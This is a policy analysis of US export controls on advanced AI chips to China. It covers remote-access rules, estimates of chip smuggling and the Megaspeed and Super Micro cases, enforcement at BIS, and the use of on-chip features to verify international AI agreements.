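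A tariff on imports can raise money from sales to China because the chips must pass through the United States first. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country for testing, and the importer pays the tariff then. The tariff on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500. This looks like a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had made the 15% deal so doubtful.

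The Chinese government again held up these sales. In mid-January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the H200 was not permitted. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

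### The proposal to rent chips to China

RAND's unreviewed commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared in the week that Trump announced the 15% deal. CNAS republished the opening on 15 August without a byline. A CNAS newsletter (2025) lists the piece next to the words "Analysis from Geoffrey Gertz, Janet Egan, Liza Tobin, Lennart Heim, and Matt Pottinger". Egan and Heim are plausible authors because both had written about cloud computing and export controls, but it is unclear from the newsletter who wrote the piece.

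The proposal is that American cloud companies should buy the chips, keep them, and sell Chinese customers the use of them over the internet. The commentary gives four reasons:

- **Control:** a chip sold to China is "gone forever", whereas a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time.
- **Monitoring:** the cloud company can check who its customers are and look for links to the Chinese military. A customer also finds it harder to pass on access than to resell a chip.
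- **Leverage:** each renewal of a contract is a chance to negotiate. A buyer of chips comes back only every three or four years.
- **Revenue:** Nvidia earns money from the cloud company, which then earns money from the Chinese customer.

The argument about control holds only for future computing, because nobody can take back computing that a customer has already used. A Chinese developer that rented 30,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. It could then download the weights and run the model on its own chips in China. Ending its access in the fourth month would prevent the next model but would not affect the one it had already trained. Renting gives Washington more control over a customer that needs a steady supply of compute, such as a company that serves millions of users.

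Monitoring depends on the cloud companies, which would have to identify customers hidden behind shell companies and resellers, and report or cut off customers who pay them well. No American rule required this in August 2025, because the Commerce Department had not finalized its 2024 rule on cloud customers. Checking what customers do is even harder, since cloud companies normally promise not to look at their data. A provider can see that a customer is using 10,000 chips at once for two months, which probably means a large training run, but it cannot easily tell whether the model is for translation or for planning cyberattacks.

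The commentary's argument also depends on the provider being within reach of American law. Its examples are Amazon and Microsoft, which Washington can inspect and punish. It would be harder for Washington to do either to a small company in Malaysia that bought its chips through a distributor, even though the Chinese customer gets the same service from it.

Suppose a cloud company buys an H100 for $30,000 and rents it out for $2 an hour. If customers use it 70% of the time for four years, they pay about $49,000, from which the company must cover electricity and the building. This is a gain over a single sale if the chip would otherwise stand idle. But if American customers are waiting for chips, the company could earn about as much by renting to them instead of Chinese customers.

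Renting has one clear advantage over selling. The Chinese military is unlikely to run secret work on computers owned by an American company, so rented chips are less useful to it than chips in its own buildings. It could still use a model that a civilian company had trained on rented chips.

### The case for selling and the case against both

Supporters of sales argue that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers, while sales would keep the Chinese market for American companies and help pay for their research. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off American chips would push China to get better at developing its own and so weaken American leadership.

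Administration officials added that Chinese developers who used Nvidia's chips would come to depend on American technology in general. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) considered this unlikely in the long term. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) objected that the White House had borrowed the idea from 5G networks, and that AI works differently.

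The Chinese government's behaviour supports the sceptics. When officials told companies not to buy the H20, sales almost stopped, even though Nvidia's software is convenient and Chinese engineers know it well. A government that can do this can also limit its companies' dependence on American chips, by letting them buy those chips while Huawei's are scarce and turning them towards Huawei as its production grows. Beijing would probably support Huawei whether or not Washington allowed sales, so a ban may speed up Chinese chipmaking less than Brookings fears.

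Some writers thought the United States could sell chips to China and still stay ahead. A few days after the H200 decision, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump could still keep the American lead. In April 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposed that export rules should protect America's lead in total compute instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind, which is close to Heim's view of what matters.

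The cap in the January rule partly achieves that. For every H200 that goes to China, at least two have gone to American customers, who can also buy Blackwell chips. But chips that China makes, smuggles or rents don't count towards the cap. And if China started with a tenth of America's compute, sales at half the American rate would raise its share considerably.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opposes both selling and renting advanced chips to China. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and described remote access as a dangerous loophole. The technical argument for this position is that a training run produces the same weights whether the developer owns or rents the chips, so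 anyone who wants to slow Chinese training has to restrict both.

The drawback of a full ban is that it gives up the oversight and control that renting allows. An American cloud provider can monitor a Chinese customer to some extent and can cut it off, but Washington has no influence over a data centre that the customer builds in China with Huawei chips. Refusing to rent therefore makes most sense if Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace the lost computing power, and Heim thought in early 2025 that it could not.

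### How remote access became the target

From November 2023, Chinese companies needed a licence to buy controlled chips, even for their foreign subsidiaries, but they could rent the same chips from others. BIS repeated the licence requirement on 31 May 2026 because the repeal of the diffusion framework had confused exporters, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

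That gap came from BIS's conclusion, in January 2009 and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, because nothing leaves the data centre except the results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how this interpretation left data centres free to serve customers who could not have imported the chips. For example, a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore might be refused 5,000 H100s for a building in Johor, but it could use all of them if a Malaysian company bought them.

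Southeast Asia suited this rental business because the US did not require a licence to export chips to Malaysia, where data centres were growing very quickly. One provider was Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US authorities also suspect it of smuggling, by diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to bring remote access under the export control law. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, presented the vote as the end of geographical limits on US controls. That was premature because the Senate had not passed the bill, and by mid-November the bill still had not become law.

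### What the November 2026 rule forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule restricts exports of the chips rather than declaring remote access to be an export. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

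Significant means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months, or run about 95 copies of Llama 3 405B at 8 bits per weight. The threshold therefore blocks the largest training runs very effectively but leaves room for small developers and modest services.

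BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. A customer therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It could run a finished model on all ten, though it could not easily train one large model that way because the groups would have to exchange data.

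The rule also covers chips that are already abroad:

- If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, it needs a licence, even if its owner took no part in the original export.
- A data centre that was doing so before the rule has 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".
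- The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all large rentals. It also does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would obviously benefit. This exemption could be hard to enforce, because chips used to recommend videos can also be used to train a language model. A data centre would have to know what its customer was doing as well as who the customer was.

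Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to object and can file comments until 19 January 2027.

The restriction applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese developer could apparently still rent a chip that an American company buys and uses in Texas. Wiley Rein similarly finds that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it. Lawler's bill could close this gap by giving BIS authority over remote access itself.

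### Five more countries and the foundry provisions

BIS added a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the final users are. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also threatened import restrictions and stricter export controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

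The third part of the rule concerns companies that design their own chips and pay a foundry, such as TSMC, to make them. A Chinese company that can't buy or rent enough Nvidia chips might try to have its own designs made through a business in another country, much as Huawei used an intermediary to get dies from TSMC.

BIS had responded to that danger in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries, and the companies that package and test chips, to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described three ways to overcome this presumption. They involve approved designers, approved packaging companies, or authorised designers that meet set criteria. The November rule leaves fewer of these ways open to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A designer in Malaysia may therefore find it harder to get its chips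 from TSMC, even if it has no connection with China.

### The rule beside the rental proposal and the repealed framework

BIS also used the November rule to remove most of the AI diffusion framework from the regulations, including the control on model weights. It had stopped enforcing the framework eighteen months earlier. The new approach is narrower because it sets no national caps and focuses on Chinese customers and five countries.

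| Case | Diffusion framework | After the repeal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Polish company buys 20,000 H100s | Licence, within Poland's cap | No licence | No licence |
| A Malaysian company buys 1,500 H100s | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| A US cloud company installs 50,000 H100s in Malaysia | Allowed with validated status, within 7% and 25% limits | No licence | No licence, but the exporter reports |
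| A Chinese developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Largely allowed, with limits on very large training runs | Largely allowed | The data centre's chips need a licence |

The first three rows assume that the data centre does not serve Chinese companies above the threshold. For small buyers in the five countries, the new rule is stricter than the framework would have been. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the framework's low-volume exception as 26.9 million TPP per company per year, more than twice the amount a data centre may now provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

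The rental proposal and the November rule both focus on who uses a chip, wherever it is. The commentary recommended remote access as the safer way to do business with China, while BIS treated it as a way around the controls. They differ partly because the commentary had American cloud companies in mind and BIS was worried mainly about data centres in other countries. An American company can still put chips in Malaysia without a licence, and can still apply for a licence to serve large Chinese customers. If BIS approved such applications only for American companies, the result would be much like what the commentary proposed.

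BIS cites no RAND work in the rule's summary or in its opening explanation of why the controls are needed, and the January rule does not cite RAND either. Anyone looking for RAND's influence on the November rule would also have to look beyond the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order told agencies to use for AI.)

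That unusual statement followed a public quarrel. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department the week before of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. The Megaspeed affair is a much more likely reason for the timing than the rental proposal, which had been public for 15 months.

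### The AI Overwatch Act

Meanwhile, Congress was trying to limit the administration's freedom to allow chip sales. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips and let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China, much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, a week after BIS made H200 sales to China possible.

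As of early December 2026 the bill was not law, but like the Chip Security Act it was due to go into the annual defence bill. The ban would mainly affect Blackwell chips, which BIS already refuses by default, so it would mostly stop a president from changing that policy without Congress. The licence review could matter more for the H200. BIS could still approve a sale case by case, but members of Congress would see the licence and could try to block it.

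## Smuggling and diversion: estimates, cases and RAND's part in the debate

RAND's researchers have written about smuggling mostly in passing, and RAND appears to have published no estimate of how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. The two leading estimates come from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Two large cases suggest that closer checks on buyers would have detected signs of smuggling before any mechanism inside the chips could have.

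### What RAND's researchers have contributed

Epoch AI compared its figures with the other main public estimates, listing only those from CNAS and ChinaTalk. The closest thing to a RAND study of smuggling is a short series of posts by Lennart Heim in April 2025 about Taiwanese trade data. In his commentaries on DeepSeek, Heim called for more money and technical staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The August 2025 commentary on renting chips to China, which CNAS's website credits to Janet Egan and Heim, touched on chip resale. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, RAND's February 2026 report on export controls is mainly about how government agencies work together.

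Others in the debate use RAND's work to explain why chips matter. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch cited Heim's DeepSeek commentary for a remark by DeepSeek's founder about the chip shortage, not for a claim about smuggling. Konstantin Pilz, who had worked with Heim at RAND, was one of six people who gave Epoch feedback on its estimate.

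### Heim's reading of the Malaysian trade data

Heim noticed that Taiwan, where companies assemble many AI servers, had sharply increased its exports to Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Heim thought the pattern was consistent with AI chips. He did not claim that anyone had smuggled the equipment, but suggested that buyers might be rushing to get their chips before the diffusion framework's May deadline, or that companies might be processing the equipment in Malaysia before sending it elsewhere.

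The data is limited because Taiwan publishes these exports under a customs heading that covers everything from laptops to AI servers. Laptops probably do not explain much of the increase, since exports under the heading were tiny in March 2023 and rose sharply that December, soon after BIS tightened its controls. If all $1.87 billion had gone on AI servers at around $34,000 per chip, it would have bought about 55,000 chips, which is the upper limit at that price.

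Even a perfect count of servers arriving in Malaysia would not show how many left. Malaysia was building data centres very quickly, and its import figures do not distinguish servers meant for them from servers bound for Shenzhen. Its export figures would not help much either, because smugglers lie about what they are shipping. Chinese chip sellers told reporters they relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

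Later figures did not settle the matter. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. A rush before the deadline, smuggling or a construction boom could each explain the increase. The figures also came from the same X account that Heim had credited, so they do not independently support his reading.

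Research on particular buyers can show more than national totals do. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny, a description that fits Megaspeed.

### How analysts estimate what they cannot see

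Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald based the CNAS estimate on reports from six news outlets, extrapolating from the known cases. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and ship some of them to China.

Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much each one buys, so Fist and Grunewald gave each quantity a range. They then ran a simulation that picked a value from every range and calculated the total, many times over. The totals for 2024 ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

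They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warns that this data is patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both the supplying and receiving ends of the trade. Its first method starts with indictments and press reports about chips leaving lawful supply chains. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and those involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become public.

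The total depends heavily on that last step, as a simplified version shows. If three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the others reached China, that makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after a further 20% reduction for inaccurate reports. The true total is then about 190,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80% of all smuggling, 610,000 if they have found a quarter, and 1.5 million if they have found 10%.

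Epoch's own range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch chose a median of about 25%, partly because of research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch's second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips a year each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to around 146,000. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

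### Why the estimates differ

The gap between 140,000 and 660,000 looks like a serious disagreement, but most of it comes from the period and the unit. CNAS counted chips in 2024, while Epoch counted H100-equivalents over a longer period. Epoch's comparison separates the two, using slightly different CNAS figures from the published ones:

| Median estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
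| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, the two estimates differ by 33,000 chips. Epoch assumed that more of the smuggled chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s, which widens the gap between the estimates when they are measured in computing power. For 2025, Epoch assumed that about half were Blackwell chips. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so smugglers could move much more computing power without moving many more chips.

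The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates share inputs, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its range for the number of Chinese sellers in 2024 from CNAS. If the newspapers that counted those sellers missed most of the market, all three estimates may be too low.

The width of Epoch's range matters for policy. Epoch estimates that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's compute at the low end of the range and well over half at the high end. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei amount to about a million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips but well below the top of its range.

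These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimated in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026) that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with diverting Nvidia servers to China. Super Micro sold $2.5 billion worth of the servers, containing about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate, to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, this company could not have stored or used that many servers, and brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China.

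Press reports identify the buyer as a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the people involved used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

The prosecutors have not proved their allegations, and they give a specific figure for only part of the trade. They say $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 16,000 chips at the average price in the case. Epoch therefore allows for anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion worth having arrived.

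### Megaspeed's purchases and the missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Most of its known business was legal at the time. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some chips to China, which the company denies.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to audit them. Nvidia found about 86,000 but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it has not said how many were there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

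Grunewald also cites a report, from two people who know a former Megaspeed executive, that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's. If few were, the total from known allegations would rise to almost 400,000 chips, close to Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Epoch would then have to raise its estimate or assume that most smuggling becomes known.

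The government suspected Megaspeed long before the public heard much about it. The Department of Justice (2026) says that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

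### The December 2026 hearings

The Megaspeed case reached Congress after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted on 1 December that public records established neither spying nor illegal diversion.

House members questioned Huang in private that day for about 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But by the end of the interview he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone there, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported both statements. They are compatible, because buyers other than Megaspeed could have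 diverted the chips, but Huang had spent much of 2025 saying there was no evidence of any diversion.

Huang could not tell the House how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reported that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". A Republican committee chair accused him of "willful blindness", meaning he had deliberately avoided finding out (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026).

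Huang was no more precise at the public Senate hearing on 3 December. McGuire (2026) wrote in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the hearings' most important task was to establish how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and that Huang could not or would not say. Knowing the number would also improve the public estimates, because Megaspeed's missing chips make up almost 40% of the computing power in Epoch's list of cases.

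### What would have raised an alarm

Ordinary vetting would have worked earliest in the Megaspeed case. In November 2023 Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after a new Singaporean company became its owner. Three weeks before the change of ownership, BIS had blocked sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. McGuire reports that Megaspeed had no customers, no experience running data centres and $5.7 million in cash at the end of the year. It went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

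No official had to examine these purchases, because Megaspeed was nominally a Singaporean company and its chips needed no licence. Under the AI diffusion framework, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia would have needed approval to buy more than about 1,700 H100s a year. The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires licences for exports to both countries.

Vetting would also have helped with the Super Micro sales. Anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's electricity supply could have seen the problem. But prosecutors have charged people from the seller itself, and a dishonest seller will not report a suspicious customer, so Nvidia or BIS would have had to check independently.

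Location verification would probably have caught the Super Micro servers after the first few deliveries. Dummy equipment that fools an inspector counting boxes cannot sign a message with a key from inside a real chip, and servers that never ran in Thailand would never have sent a response from there. If 16,000 chips really reached China in two months, though, quarterly checks could have come too late for all of them. A better rule would require the buyer to prove that each delivery is running at the declared location before receiving the next.

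The same checks would have been less conclusive for Megaspeed. They could have confirmed that the 86,000 chips in data centres were where Nvidia thought they were. But a chip in a box cannot respond to a check, so one in a Malaysian warehouse would have looked the same as one that smugglers had taken to China and disconnected. If Nvidia is right that it later found nearly all the missing chips, the checks would have raised false alarms about many of them, and someone would still have had to visit the warehouses.

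Checks that stay with the chip have an advantage when chips are resold. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips after June 2025 from Nvidia's other customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Sellers did not need a licence to supply Aivres because export controls do not stop Chinese-owned companies from buying AI chips inside the United States. Nvidia's decision to block a customer does not stop other suppliers from selling to it, but a chip that fails to report from its declared location triggers the same alert regardless of who sold it.

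With month-long offline licences, the regulator could also have penalised diversion by refusing renewal, and a chip in China would have stopped working within about a month. But Megaspeed had real data centres and could have kept requesting licences for missing chips, so the regulator would have needed location checks as well. Licensing would also have come too late for many of these chips, because even if a firmware version had been ready within a year of RAND's January 2024 paper, it would have missed the sales of 2023 and 2024.

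None of these mechanisms would have flagged Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba. The chips were in the declared place, and the owner could have obtained licences for them honestly. The same is true of a March 2025 case in which Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home (Fortune (2025)). Only rules about customers can deal with such cases, and before November 2026 the rules mostly allowed them.

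### BIS's staff, budget and penalties

In December 2024 a Senate report found that BIS lacked the resources to enforce export controls. Fortune (2024) put its budget at about $191 million, essentially unchanged since 2010 after inflation. Peters (2026), who leads the part of BIS that investigates violations, reports that it received $87 million of this in the 2025 fiscal year. Megaspeed spent more than 50 times that $87 million on Nvidia chips.

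The budget has since grown, though by less than the administration wanted. The White House asked for a 77% increase in BIS's 2026 budget, but Huizenga told a House hearing that the Senate had agreed to only 23%. In July, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to raise spending on enforcement from $122 million to $301 million. That would increase enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669 and the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. At a hearing in February, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove had said that only 11 officers were checking on buyers overseas.

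The government has brought more cases despite these limits. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. BIS's fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, though several of the largest recent penalties were for selling chipmaking equipment or design software.

Peters argued that fines are still too low to deter violations. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He contrasted this with the law on arms exports, which allows about $1.2 million per transaction, but that limit is higher only for small sales. A $120 million order for AI servers could already bring a fine of $240 million.

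A better argument for higher fines rests on the odds of being caught. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $200 million, a markup at the top of Epoch's range. If the authorities detect one sale in four and always impose the maximum fine, the average fine is $50 million per sale, half the profit. Raising the maximum to four times the value, which IANS (2026) reports that Peters suggested as a starting point, would raise the average fine to $100 million, equal to the profit. But a shell company can disappear before BIS fines it, so higher fines would mainly affect companies with something to lose, such as Nvidia and Super Micro. Prison sentences probably matter more to individual smugglers.

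### How far companies can police themselves

Nvidia says that it obeyed the rules, never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, and blocked the company voluntarily. BIS can send these letters to formally notify a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Meeks asked why the administration had not shared its concerns. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records and provide a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

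This part of Nvidia's defence is fairly strong. BIS had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and did not need a new rule, a larger budget or a tracking device to write a letter. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether technical controls in chips can replace enforcement by institutions. They could not have replaced it in Megaspeed's case, because the government already had a warning and took months to act on it.

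However, Nvidia knew things about Megaspeed that BIS did not. It dealt with the company as a certified partner and could have asked how a business with $5.7 million in cash would pay for its orders. Nvidia profited from the sales and later counted the chips itself. McGuire concludes that the hearings pointed to a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and showed the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. The Senate report had warned in 2024 that BIS relied too much on chip companies' voluntary compliance.

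Companies cannot simply leave the checks to BIS, which has far fewer people than it would need to visit every large buyer. But companies' own visits have also failed to catch smuggling. One reported order of 2,400 chips was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the customer had installed the servers properly, yet Epoch counts those chips as smuggled. An inspector who is there to check the installation may have no reason to ask whether the customer should have the servers at all.

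CNAS suggested ways to learn what companies know without relying on their goodwill. BIS could require a notice for every export or change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would have shown the agency how quickly Megaspeed was buying. Congress could also reward employees who report violations. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) said that insiders have too little incentive to come forward. A comparable programme for financial fraud has helped the US government collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A reward might have worked well in the Super Micro case, where warehouse staff or brokers could have known that the servers were being shipped onward long before an inspector did.

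## Using hardware to verify international agreements on AI

The chip features that enforce export controls could also help verify an international agreement on AI. Instead of denying each other chips, rival states would let each other check how they used them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, concluded that states could eventually do this in six largely independent ways, but that nobody had yet built many of the necessary technologies or tested them against serious attacks.

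### How consent changes the problem

Many of the proposals rely on attestation, in which a chip uses a private key to sign a statement about its software or the work it has done. Export regulators can accept these statements because they trust the American manufacturer and distrust only the buyer. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would also distrust the other's manufacturers. Chinese officials would suspect that Nvidia had added a hidden function at Washington's request, and American officials would suspect Huawei of doing the same for Beijing.

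Denying chips to a country can make a later agreement with it harder to verify, because inspectors need to know where the chips are and smugglers hide them. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers had taken enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for more than 100 clusters, each equivalent to 5,000 H100s. China would have to declare these chips, or inspectors would have to find them.

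The two policies could also support each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could confirm how a country used its chips, the US government might not need to ban chip sales to the whole country. Governments could threaten to impose export controls on a country that broke the agreement.

### The rules and the state that wants to break them

Baker and colleagues do not propose a treaty. They ask how states could check rules about the models, data and code in large-scale AI work, and give examples such as these:

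- Developers must regularly test their most powerful models for risks to international security.
- Developers must stop training or widely deploying a model while its risks are unmanageable.
- Developers must disclose their most powerful models, the compute they used for training, or the results of tests.
- A country must share access to its best models with other countries.
- Governments must restrict powerful models specialised for military purposes.

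Inspectors would check all of these in much the same way, by finding out which models, data and code a developer had used and then running tests on them. Even if a developer follows a rule, the rule may not achieve its purpose. For example, a developer could pass every required test of whether its models help with biological weapons, without cheating, because the tests were poor.

The paper defines large-scale work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. At the low end, 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of full speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what Epoch estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the paper, governments might set the threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. That would be less intrusive but would miss models like Kimi.

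The paper assumes that a major government wants to hide a violation and that its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and AI developers may all help. Most computer security research assumes that at least one of these parties is honest. The inspected country also has reason to fear the inspectors, who might steal model weights or sabotage a data centre.

Each country would first declare its large clusters and what it had used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

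1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no hidden clusters.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching it on each of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, it would build a hidden cluster, and the real detection rate would be about 30%.

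### Security features inside the chips

The on-chip layer starts with secure boot, which prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. The approved software could record which code and data produced each result, then sign the record as a certificate. The chip would also keep a count of certificates, which its owner could not change. If the count stood at 500 and the owner handed over 499 certificates, inspectors would know one was missing.

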